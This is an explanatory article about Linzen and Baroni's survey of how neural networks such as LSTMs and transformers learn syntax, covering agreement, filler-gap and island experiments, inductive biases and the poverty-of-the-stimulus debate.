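# "Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning": Linzen and Baroni's survey of what neural networks learn about syntax

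## The article, its question and the networks it covers

*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2021), by Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni, surveys experiments on what artificial neural networks learn about syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. An artificial neural network is a system that turns input numbers into output numbers using weights learned from examples, and "deep learning" is the current name for work with many-layered networks. The preprint, Linzen and Baroni (2020), came out in April 2020. The *Annual Review of Linguistics* published the article online on September 21, 2020, and printed it in volume 7, pages 195 to 212.

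Linzen moved from Johns Hopkins University to New York University between the preprint and the printed version. Baroni worked at Facebook AI Research in Paris and at two institutions in Barcelona, the Catalan Institute for Research and Advanced Studies and Universitat Pompeu Fabra. Both had helped build the field they were surveying. Linzen co-wrote the 2016 experiment on verb agreement that the survey presents first, as well as the experiments it covers on how networks form questions. Baroni co-wrote the study that traced agreement to single units inside a network, and they both co-wrote a 2018 study of agreement in four languages. This matters because they chose which studies to treat as representative. However, their own papers include some of the weakest results for networks, such as Marvin and Linzen's finding that networks did poorly on sentence types that are rare in ordinary text.

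Many linguists hold that children could not learn a language without innate grammatical knowledge. The question behind the survey is whether the success of neural networks weakens their case in this old dispute. Earlier language software used symbols that a linguist would recognize, such as parse trees, which are diagrams of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Standard networks have no parse trees built in. They learn whatever grammar they acquire from large amounts of text, with the help of general design features that have little to do with grammar. Yet by 2020 such networks translated well enough for everyday use and wrote long stretches of grammatical prose.

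Much of the dispute concerns hierarchical structure, the grouping of words into nested phrases. Rules of syntax depend on this grouping rather than on the linear order of words. Linzen and Baroni's example is "The length of the forewings is". The verb is singular because its subject is the whole phrase "the length of the forewings", whose main noun is "length". The plural "forewings" stands right before the verb, but it belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject and does not affect the verb. Someone who made the verb agree with the nearest noun would wrongly write "are". A noun like "forewings", which comes between the subject's main noun and the verb and differs from that main noun in number, is called an attractor.

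Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is a classic reason for thinking that a preference for hierarchical rules is innate. As Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, a learner has to find the correct generalization in a set of candidates, but the speech that children hear is too limited and ambiguous to rule out most of the others. For example, the question "Can my walrus giggle?", from Linzen's *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2019), fits both a rule that fronts the statement's first auxiliary verb and a rule that fronts the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results only for statements like "My walrus that will eat can giggle", and a child may never hear the matching question. Children still settle on the main-clause rule, so, according to the argument,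 they must bring linguistic biases to learning that guide them to it.

A network that learned the right rules from text alone would look like a counterexample. Good translations are poor evidence that it has done so, because an application can succeed by handling common constructions, while rare ones are often the most informative for theory. Linzen had found that in English Wikipedia, 95% of subject-verb pairs have no attractor between them, and only 0.25% have three or more. A program that matched every verb to the nearest noun would therefore be right about 95% of the time without any grasp of structure. For this reason, Linzen and Baroni cover only experiments that use methods from linguistics and psycholinguistics, with test sentences in which a shortcut and the real rule give different answers.

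### How networks learn and how they handle words

The basic component of a network, a unit, does very little. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve such as the sigmoid:

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

With inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −1.5 and the output is about 0.18. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next. With enough units, a network can in theory approximate any function. Training, not the designer, sets the weights, which start out random. For each example, the network computes an output, and the training procedure compares it with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated over all the examples and makes no reference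 to nouns, phrases or subjects.

A network first converts each word into a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts these vectors along with the weights, so that words with similar contexts or meanings end up with similar vectors. In Linzen and Baroni's toy illustration, "table" is (1, 2.5, 3), "desk" is (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) and "dog" is (2.1, −3, 4), so "table" is about 0.3 from "desk" and about 5.7 from "dog". Real systems use much longer vectors.

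Processing sentences requires a network that can handle word order and distance. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as its memory of everything so far. At each word it computes a new hidden state $h_t$ from the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current word's vector $x_t$. It cannot go back to earlier states, so every update must preserve whatever it will need later. In practice, plain recurrent networks do this badly. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where the plural "flights" must still be available at "were", after a closer singular noun. They explain that the hidden state has to serve the current prediction while storing information for later ones, and that the error signal that drives learning tends to shrink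 toward zero as training carries it back over many words.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases both problems with a separate memory vector $c_t$ and a set of gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each word from the current word and the previous hidden state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

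The symbol $\odot$ means component-by-component multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old memory stays, the add gate $i_t$ determines how much of the new candidate information $g_t$ goes in, and the output gate $o_t$ determines how much of the memory affects the present prediction. In the forewings sentence, some component of the memory could store "singular" at "length". If its forget gate is near 1 and its add gate near 0 at "forewings", the stored value reaches the verb intact. The equations make such a solution possible, but training sets the weights behind the gates, and experiments are needed to find out whether it arrives at anything like this.

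Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running memory altogether. In their design, the transformer, the network computes three vectors from each word: a query, a key and a value. To update the word at one position, it compares that word's query with the keys of the words it may draw on, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions. For all positions together,

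$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function does the conversion into weights. Several such computations, or heads, run side by side in each layer (eight in the original version). For the forewings sentence the difference is easy to state. When an LSTM predicts the verb, its information about "length" has already passed through three updates, for "of", "the" and "forewings". A transformer can draw on "length" as directly as on "forewings". It pays for this by losing track of order, because attention by itself treats a sentence as an unordered collection, so the designers add a code for its position to each word's vector.

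Neither design has a built-in parse tree or preference for phrases. Transformers train faster because they can process all the words of a training text in parallel, whereas an LSTM has to finish one word before it starts on the next. Vaswani and colleagues used a transformer to reach a new best result in machine translation after as little as twelve hours on eight graphics processors. This efficiency later made it practical to train on very large collections of text.

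### Three ways of training

The survey covers studies of networks trained on three different tasks, and the training task strongly affects what an experiment can show.

A classifier receives a sequence and outputs a label. It learns from labeled examples, such as sentences marked "acceptable" or "unacceptable". In the 2016 agreement experiment, the examples were sentence beginnings labeled by whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural. If a classifier does well on new sentences, its architecture can learn the distinction from explicit instruction. Children get little such instruction, so this result doesn't show whether a learner would pick up the rule without it.

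Training a language model requires only raw text. The model gives a probability to each word that could come next, and training raises the probability of the word that does. If the text is "The children went outside to play", for example, training raises the probability of "play" after "to". BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2019, is a variant that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Training reduces the actual word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. In natural logarithms, a word with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7. Researchers can also use surprisal to test a trained model, by checking whether an ungrammatical continuation has a higher surprisal than a grammatical one. Since the training text doesn't label subjects or plurals, success on this test is evidence that ordinary text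 contains enough information for that architecture to learn the pattern. Today's chatbots begin as language models and are then trained further on instructions, human preferences and reasoning problems, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. The language models in the survey were trained only to predict words.

A sequence-to-sequence network learns from pairs of sequences. Its encoder processes the input sequence, and its decoder produces the output sequence from the result. These networks are usually used for translation, but a pair can also consist of a statement and its question, such as "My walrus can giggle" and "Can my walrus giggle?". Experimenters can leave out every pair that would distinguish the main-clause rule from the first-auxiliary rule, train a network on data that fit both, and then see which rule it applies to a new case. The result shows the network's inductive bias, meaning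 whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. The setup is artificial, because children do not learn questions by converting statements and the training sentences in these experiments came from a small invented fragment of English.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Most of the studies that Linzen and Baroni review used LSTMs. Transformers were already common in 2020, but the authors judged that it was not yet clear how the two architectures differ in linguistic ability when trained on the same amount of text. Linzen had reported a 2018 comparison by Tran, Bisazza and Monz in which an attention-only network predicted the average word better than a recurrent one, yet made three times as many agreement errors in sentences with four attractors.

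The field has since moved almost completely to transformers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in language models, calls them the dominant model as of 2026 and excludes LSTM studies by design. It also finds a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge, so the survey's most general finding holds for transformers too. Findings about the inner workings of LSTMs do not carry over in the same way, because transformers have no forget gate or running memory to implement the same mechanism.

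Recurrence has made a partial return. Attention needs a lot of computation on long texts, because the amount grows with the square of the length, while a recurrent layer updates a memory of fixed size. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), models that mix the two kinds of layer often match or beat models built on attention alone. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.5 among several strong open-weight examples. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent-style layers for every attention layer. These recurrent designs are newer than the LSTM, but they also compress earlier input into a fixed-size state.

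Transformers do not clearly outperform LSTMs when both are trained on the same small amount of text. *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that an LSTM trained on roughly as much text as a child's language experience, at most about 100 million words, scored higher on BLiMP than a transformer trained from scratch. BLiMP is a benchmark of paired sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, that differ in one respect. The paper tentatively suggests that transformers use small amounts of data inefficiently. One comparison cannot settle the point, but it suggests that the older LSTM experiments are still relevant to questions about children, who hear fewer than 100 million words by age five, while large language models now train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

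### What Linzen and Baroni conclude

Linzen and Baroni conclude that networks learn a surprising amount about syntax but fall short of human competence. They draw on studies of agreement, of the link between a word like "who" and the gap where it is interpreted, and of other constructions. Networks learn some real abstractions but combine them with rough shortcuts, which fail on rarer and more deeply nested sentences. Linzen and Baroni also report that researchers have traced agreement to identifiable units inside the networks in a few cases. They warn, however, that a property that can be decoded from a network's internal state may not affect the network's behavior.

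Linzen and Baroni hold that no learner is a blank slate, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many generalizations and something has to favor one of them. In a neural network, the architecture and initial weights do this. If a network mastered human syntax, Linzen and Baroni would accept this as evidence that a particular innate principle is unnecessary, such as a restriction to Merge, the operation that combines two elements into a larger unit in Chomsky's theory. They would not accept it as evidence that statistical learning from data is enough on its own, since the network's biases also contributed.

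Linzen and Baroni add that networks made to follow parse trees behave more like people and need less data for some generalizations. The tools for building in anything more specific were immature in 2020, so Linzen and Baroni advise against reading much into failures. They stress that the training text of commercial systems differs from a child's experience in kind as well as in amount, and they urge linguists to train their own networks on suitable data. They propose fairly modest uses for networks in the study of human language. If a network with known weaknesses passes a test meant for people, the test was probably too easy, and a network's errors can suggest where to look for human ones. If human grammar is itself a toolbox of tricks, as some linguists believe, they suggest that the gap between networks and people may be one of quantity, and that researchers could then learn something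 from networks about grammatical competence as well as performance.

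## Testing syntax by what a network predicts

The simplest way to test whether a network has learned a rule of syntax is to stop a sentence just before a word that the rule governs and see what the network predicts. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, did this with English verbs. In their number prediction test, a network receives the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the coming verb will be singular or plural. The right answer here is plural, because the subject's main noun is "keys". Any sentence with a present-tense verb contains both a problem and its answer, so they collected about 1.35 million problems from Wikipedia without marking subjects by hand. They trained a small LSTM on 9% of these, giving it the right answer each time, and kept 90% for testing so that they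 would have enough examples of rare kinds of sentence.

The network was wrong in only 0.83% of the test sentences. But most English verbs have no attractor before them, so this low error rate is weak evidence that the network learned syntax. For comparison, the researchers trained another network on the nouns alone, which in the example above are "keys" and "cabinet". It still got about 95% right without any of the small words that signal structure.

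When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to around 6%. With four attractors it was 17.6%, compared with up to 84% for the nouns-only version. The full network must therefore have picked up something about structure from the other words. It also relied heavily on those words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% if a word like "that" introduced the clause and 25% if nothing did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

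These results came from a network trained explicitly on verb number. To see what a network learns without such training, Linzen and colleagues also trained a language model, an LSTM of the same size, and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Its error rate was 6.78% overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that networks needed more direct training.

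### Raw text and nonsense sentences

Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained larger and more carefully tuned LSTM language models on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages, and tested them on sentences in which at least three words separate the two agreeing words. In the earlier test, a network could sometimes predict the correct verb form without using the sentence's structure. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", for example, it could choose the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To address this, they made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing its content words with random ones of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance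 and finds", where "finds" should still be more probable than "find".

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a simple model that counts sequences of up to five words. It did poorly on nonsense sentences, so familiar word sequences cannot explain the LSTMs' success on them. The LSTMs lost between 7 and 14 percentage points when meaning no longer helped, so they had partly relied on meaning, but they kept most of their accuracy. The English result is the weakest of the four and comes from only 41 original sentences of two types. Always choosing the more frequent verb form would have scored 65.9% on them.

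Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on the 2016 attractor sentences. It did much better than Google's model and came close to the network that had received explicit instruction. They credited careful tuning, though they did not work out which difference mattered. Either way, the 2016 failure was specific to the networks tested, and a network can learn a good deal about agreement from word prediction alone.

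Italian speakers recruited online also chose between the singular and plural forms. They scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, about 3 points above the LSTM in each case. Gulordava and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the networks acquire real grammatical competence. Linzen and Baroni later used it as their example of a test that was probably too easy, because LSTMs fail on some nested sentences that people manage. Some of the Italian material fits this reading, since in several constructions adjectives between the two agreeing words carry the same number marking and so offer a nearer clue. However, those adjectives cannot explain why the LSTM also equalled the speakers (92.5% against 92.3%) on nonsense sentences in which a clause separates a noun from its verb.

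### Minimal pairs and nested clauses

Sentences that test grammar most severely are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs, such as the grammatical "The author laughs" and the ungrammatical "The author laugh". A language model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Unlike the number prediction test, this method also works when the error is not confined to a single word.

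They used an LSTM of the same design as the one in the four-language study, trained on the same English text. It scored 94% on simple pairs like the one above, but 57% on "The farmer near the parents smiles". On sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", where a second subject and verb come between the main subject and its verb, it scored 50%, no better than guessing. People scored 85% on those. The LSTM also favored singular verbs, which the average doesn't show. It was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% when a plural main subject came before a singular one, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh".

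People did worse than the LSTM on the inner verb ("love" in the farmer sentence), scoring 78% to its 84%. Marvin and Linzen suggest that a nearby noun misleads the network, while people confuse the two subjects even when the wrong one is farther from the verb.

The results also varied with the choice of words, which would not happen if the network had learned a fully abstract rule. On simple agreement, the LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims". In the simplest sentences, a second version that also learned to label words with their syntactic categories was always right with "himself" and "themselves" but at chance with "herself".

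The score of 50% may understate how well the LSTM learned the grammar. The test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so differences elsewhere in a sentence can outweigh the difference at the verb. When Marvin and Linzen looked at the nested sentences word by word, they found that the LSTM typically gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

Minimal pairs also fail to distinguish whether a model can inflect any verb correctly in a given sentence from whether it puts most of its probability on correct forms of the verbs it is likely to use. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. They found that the usual tests overestimate the first ability, while models do up to 40% better on verbs they predict as likely in context. A model can thus write grammatical prose without having a rule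 that covers every verb.

### Surprisal and the link between "what" and its gap

Agreement leaves a visible mark on the verb, but other rules concern missing words. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the listener interprets "what" as the object of "devoured", although nothing stands in the object's place. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. A sentence with a filler must also have a gap, and vice versa.

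To test this, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, measured surprisal, or how unexpected a language model finds a word, after the place where a gap could be. They used logarithms to base 2, which gives surprisal in bits:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The table shows their four-sentence design with invented probabilities for the word "at".

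| Sentence | Grammatical? | Probability of "at" (invented) | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | yes | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |
| (b) I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | no | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |
| (c) I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | no | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |
| (d) I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. | yes | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |

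When there is no gap, changing "that" to "what" raises surprisal by 2 bits. When there is a gap, the same change lowers it by 2 bits. The score that matters is the difference between these two effects:

$$(S_b - S_a) - (S_d - S_c) = 2 - (-2) = 4 \text{ bits}$$

A positive score means the model connects the filler with the gap, and a score of zero means it does not. All four sentences are necessary because "what" could make everything after it harder to predict. This effect would add the same amount to (b) and (d), so the subtraction would remove it.

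Wilcox and colleagues tested Google's large LSTM and the English LSTM from the four-language study. Both connected fillers with gaps in subject, object and indirect object position. Adding up to a dozen words between the filler and the gap made little consistent difference. The score for this connection also dropped when a sentence had two gaps for one filler, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise". A model that counted word sequences scored exactly zero on all the basic tests.

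Linzen and Baroni report similar evidence from Futrell and colleagues, who found that an LSTM assigned high surprisal to the end of a sentence after "As the doctor studied the textbook", where the main clause that "as" requires is missing. An LSTM can evidently track structure that is still required to complete a sentence.

### The dispute over islands

Linguists use the term "island" for a part of a sentence where a gap cannot go, even when a filler requires one. A clause that begins with "whether" is one example. "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured at the party" is grammatical, but replacing "that" with "whether" makes it ungrammatical. Islands matter to the debate about innateness because it is hard to see how children learn them from hearing possible sentences, when nobody points out the impossible ones.

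If a network has learned an island, the link between filler and gap should weaken there. Wilcox and colleagues counted any significant drop in the score as evidence, even if the score stayed above zero, because people do not always reject such sentences outright either. By this standard, both LSTMs had learned that a gap cannot sit in an added clause such as "after the librarian placed", and had mostly learned the same about relative clauses such as "the painting that depicted". Google's model had learned the "whether" island, while the smaller model partly treated clauses with "that" as islands too.

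Both LSTMs failed on subject islands. English allows "I know who the family bought the painting by last year" but not "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction", where the gap is inside the subject. Google's model still predicted a gap in both kinds of sentence, while the smaller model predicted one less strongly in both. Linzen and Baroni call the two networks quite similar in architecture and training text, but Wilcox and colleagues note that Google's had about ten times as much training data and as many units. The opposite errors could come from this difference in scale or from chance, and two networks are too few to tell.

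In *RNN Simulations of Grammaticality Judgments on Long-distance Dependencies*, Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018) attributed apparent island effects to the complexity and position of phrases rather than to knowledge of islands. They added up the surprisal of all the words in each sentence, in natural logarithms. The average total rose from 51.3 for questions like "Who has Tim seen a portrait of?" to 60.8 for questions like "Who has a portrait that showed scared Tim?", which breaks two island rules at once. But it rose more in sentences without a gap, from 45.8 to 58.5 for yes/no questions with the same structures and from 36.4 to 50.6 for plain statements. Islands cannot cause the increase where there is no gap. They argued that a complicated phrase disturbs later predictions more when it comes early.

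In reply, Wilcox and colleagues pointed out that the "whether" sentences are no more complex than their counterparts with "that". This is a good answer, and the four-sentence design strengthens it by comparing each island sentence with versions that contain the same complicated phrase. Wilcox and colleagues also objected that their critics had used the probability of a question mark to measure the expectation of a gap. This objection is mistaken, because Chowdhury and Zamparelli used the question mark in a different test and judged islands by whole-sentence measures.

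An LSTM might also expect a gap less strongly because it loses track of everything it carries into a complicated phrase. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) tested this using expectations about gender set up by earlier words. The networks carried some of these expectations into islands, so general forgetting does not explain the results. The study also tested more kinds of island. The networks learned that a modifier cannot move away from its noun and partly learned that a gap cannot sit in one half of a phrase joined by "and", but they failed on gaps inside a clause that serves as a subject.

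Chaves (2020), in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, disagreed, arguing that LSTMs learn these dependencies and their islands very imperfectly and conjecturing that they rely on surface regularities in the training text. Linzen and Baroni describe one of the gaps in the models' knowledge as concerning questions like "How fast didn't John drive?", which are odd more because of their meaning than their structure. A model trained to predict words might have trouble with such questions even if its syntax were good.

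*Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (2020) also found mixed results with a different method, priming, which tests whether exposure to one construction changes a model's expectations about another. The networks had a general representation of the fact that fillers go with gaps, but the paper found no evidence that they had learned any of the tested constraints that the constructions share. This test is more demanding than looking for a drop in surprisal, because a network could learn each island separately and still fail it.

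The opposing claims also grew stronger. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) concluded from further tests that language models learn both the filler-gap dependency and its island constraints, and presented this as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this structure. There is now good evidence that networks learn the basic link between filler and gap. It is much less clear whether they have anything like a linguist's general constraint on islands, and the answer depends partly on how strict a standard one applies.

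### Transformers up to 2025

The best overview of transformers' behaviour is the review by Graichen and colleagues. Its clearest evidence comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, for which 25 of the 337 articles report scores. The best model matches or beats people in 7 of the 11 categories. The median score is above 85% in every agreement category but below 75% for islands and for binding, the rules that determine which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The order of difficulty is thus roughly the same as for LSTMs, with higher scores on agreement than on islands.

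The medians include small models and models trained on little text, so the low medians on islands do not show that transformers in general can't learn them. Larger models and those trained on more text score higher, and a model that does well in one category tends to do well in the others. BLiMP covers only what fits into minimal pairs, so even a high score is subject to the limits of that method.

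Results outside the benchmark cover 113 languages and vary more. Graichen and colleagues sorted languages by how much text and software exists for them and found that accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points with each step up the scale. Networks therefore seem to do best in English, which is the only language that 69% of the articles test.

The review is already somewhat dated. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of all results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. RoBERTa large, the top scorer among models with complete BLiMP results, is also a BERT variant. The search for articles stopped at the end of July 2025, so the review does not cover newer models such as GPT-5.4, which researchers have since tested on the constructions central to the innateness debate.

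## Does a network's success count against innate grammar?

Researchers who test the grammar of neural networks often present their work as a test of whether grammar is innate. They argue that neural networks start out with no innate biases and show human-like knowledge of syntax after training on ordinary text. Data alone would then be enough to learn syntax, and children would not need an innate grammar. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2022) collects versions of this argument from several papers. Chowdhury and Zamparelli, for example, wrote that a network reproducing fine-grained human intuitions would be evidence "against the innatist hypothesis". Both premises of the argument are open to doubt, for different reasons.

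### No learner is a blank slate

Linzen and Baroni argue that networks must have biases, because a learner without any could never choose among the rules that fit its examples. In their words, "the stimulus is always poor". The opposite view goes back to the debates of the 1980s and 1990s, when supporters and critics alike often portrayed networks as learning everything from data. A network's biases are very different from the ones linguists have proposed. If anything, the design of a recurrent network favors left-to-right order over phrase structure.

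In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) tested networks for such preferences. In Baroni's account, a network trains on four pairs of strings: "aabaa" gives "b", "bbabb" gives "a", "aaaaa" gives "a" and "bbbbb" gives "b". These pairs fit both a rule that picks the middle letter, which is a simple stand-in for a hierarchical rule, and a linear rule that picks the third letter. The new string "aaabaaa" separates the two rules, because its middle letter is "b" and its third letter is "a". Baroni reports that transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly preferred the middle letter, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which combine a few neighboring symbols at a time, strongly preferred the third.

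Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results for nine-letter strings are less tidy. All 100 of their convolutional networks followed the linear rule perfectly, and 69 of 100 transformers followed the hierarchical one perfectly. But LSTMs without attention followed the hierarchical rule in 5 runs and the linear rule in none, and a more sensitive measure also showed them leaning toward the middle letter. Even so, different designs learned opposite rules from the same four examples, so the data cannot have determined which rule they followed.

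This defeats the argument as stated, but a more careful version avoids the problem. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concludes that learners have biases specific to language, not just biases of some kind. A network that mastered syntax from a child's input with only general-purpose biases would be a counterexample. Linzen and Baroni accept a similar point when they say that success would show that an innate restriction to Merge is unnecessary. In *Bigger is not always better* (2025), Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, including Linzen, call such a network an existence proof. It would show that a general learner can acquire the rule, though children might still do it with the help of innate grammar.

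The repaired argument needs networks that arrive at the right rules without built-in grammar, and from no more evidence than a child has.

### Which biases lead to hierarchical rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, looked for the source of a hierarchical preference. They trained sequence-to-sequence networks to turn statements into questions, using an invented fragment of English with 75 words. In the training questions, a relative clause never modified the subject, so every example fit both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule. In training, subjects with relative clauses appeared only in sentences the networks had to copy unchanged.

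The researchers tested the networks on the kind of statement they had withheld, such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The main-clause rule turns this into "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", and the first-auxiliary rule turns it into "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?". Most networks garbled the question after the first word, so the researchers scored only that word.

In a second test, they had the networks change past-tense sentences to the present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will produce "swim". Again, the training examples fit both rules. A network with a general preference for hierarchy should pass both tests, whereas one that passes only one probably succeeds because of something specific to that task.

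| Network | Questions: main-clause rule | Present tense: agreement with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets added to the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based network, correct parses | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based network, wrong parses | 5% | 7% |

The figures are medians over 100 random starts. Two ordinary recurrent designs favored the main-clause rule for questions, but neither did so for verbs. The preference was also unstable, with the share of correct first words ranging from 17% to 90% across random starts of the simple recurrent network with attention by content. The researchers could explain part of the difference between the LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU. A GRU keeps its memory values within fixed bounds, which makes counting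 harder, and a network that cannot count well may have trouble finding the first auxiliary. When they put similar bounds on an LSTM with attention by position, its score on questions rose from 5% to 43%.

Only the tree-based networks passed both tests. They combine words in the order given by a parse tree, and the successful version used correct trees for both the input and the output. Trees that only branched to the right did not help, and neither did giving an ordinary GRU text with the correct structure marked by brackets. The tree-based networks' structure biased them toward hierarchical rules, but data could override that bias. When the training examples clearly supported the linear first-auxiliary rule, the networks learned it perfectly.

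McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. Children could still learn this structure rather than be born with it, by working it out from intonation or meaning, neither of which the networks had. The result may also depend on a training setting called dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a rate of 50% and found that low rates pushed their networks toward linear rules. They believe this explains why McCoy and colleagues, who used 10%, found so little hierarchical preference in LSTMs.

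Linzen and Baroni compare these results with an experiment by Futrell and colleagues (2019) that used natural text. With little training data, an ordinary LSTM did not keep track of whether a sentence still needed a main clause, but a network that processed words according to the correct parse did. An ordinary LSTM trained on far more text did as well as the parse-based network. Built-in structure and extra training data could therefore substitute for each other. If this holds generally, the success of a network without built-in grammar is weak evidence against innate grammar unless we know how much text the network was trained on.

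A later study weakens the case for built-in trees. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the same question data but changed what the networks had to predict. A sequence-to-sequence network learns only from its errors on the question, whereas a language model learns from its errors on every word of the statement and the question. Of five training objectives, only language modeling consistently led to hierarchical rules across five tasks. On English questions, the language models followed the main-clause rule about 75% of the time on average, and models from some random starts reached 100%. A GRU trained as a language model also generalized hierarchically.

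Ahuja and colleagues suggest that simplicity is the reason. Moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule if a learner only has to explain questions. But if it has to predict whole sentences, one hierarchical grammar may be a simpler description of them all than a separate linear rule for each pattern. In line with this, they found a hierarchical preference where a hierarchical grammar best balanced simplicity and fit, and none in a case where a linear grammar did.

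The linear rule persisted, however. About 5% of the way through training, one network followed the main-clause rule 30% of the time. Removing some of its attention heads left a smaller network that always followed that rule, and removing others left one that never did. The researchers could obtain both kinds of smaller network through most of training. Competition between the two rules may be why the random start still mattered.

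So a network can come to prefer hierarchical rules without any trees in its design, at least in a tiny artificial language. The network is still not a blank slate, because its training objective contributes part of the bias. But predicting the next word is a general-purpose task, so this bias is the kind the repaired argument requires.

### How much a child hears

In 2020 the networks with the most impressive grammar had been trained on far more words than any child hears. Linzen and Baroni cite an estimate that a child hears at most 10 million words a year. In about one year, the training text of leading models had grown from 4 billion words for BERT to 8 billion for GPT-2 and well over 100 billion for Google's T5. A child would need more than 10,000 years to hear as many words as T5 was trained on.

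The amount of training data matters because a model trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears may get plenty of the examples that children lack. Wilcox and colleagues therefore hold that a model bears on the argument only if it gets no more examples of the construction than a human learner does. They add that web text probably includes linguistics textbooks and articles that discuss the sentences used in the tests. A model trained on text also doesn't have to find words in a stream of sound, but they consider this a minor advantage for learning syntax. Models also have disadvantages, since they cannot interact with anyone while they learn.

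Wilcox and colleagues organized the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to encourage work at a realistic scale. Participants trained models on at most 100 million words of English, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers estimate that a child hears 3 to 7 million words a year, so 100 million is an upper limit on what a twelve-year-old has heard. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech.

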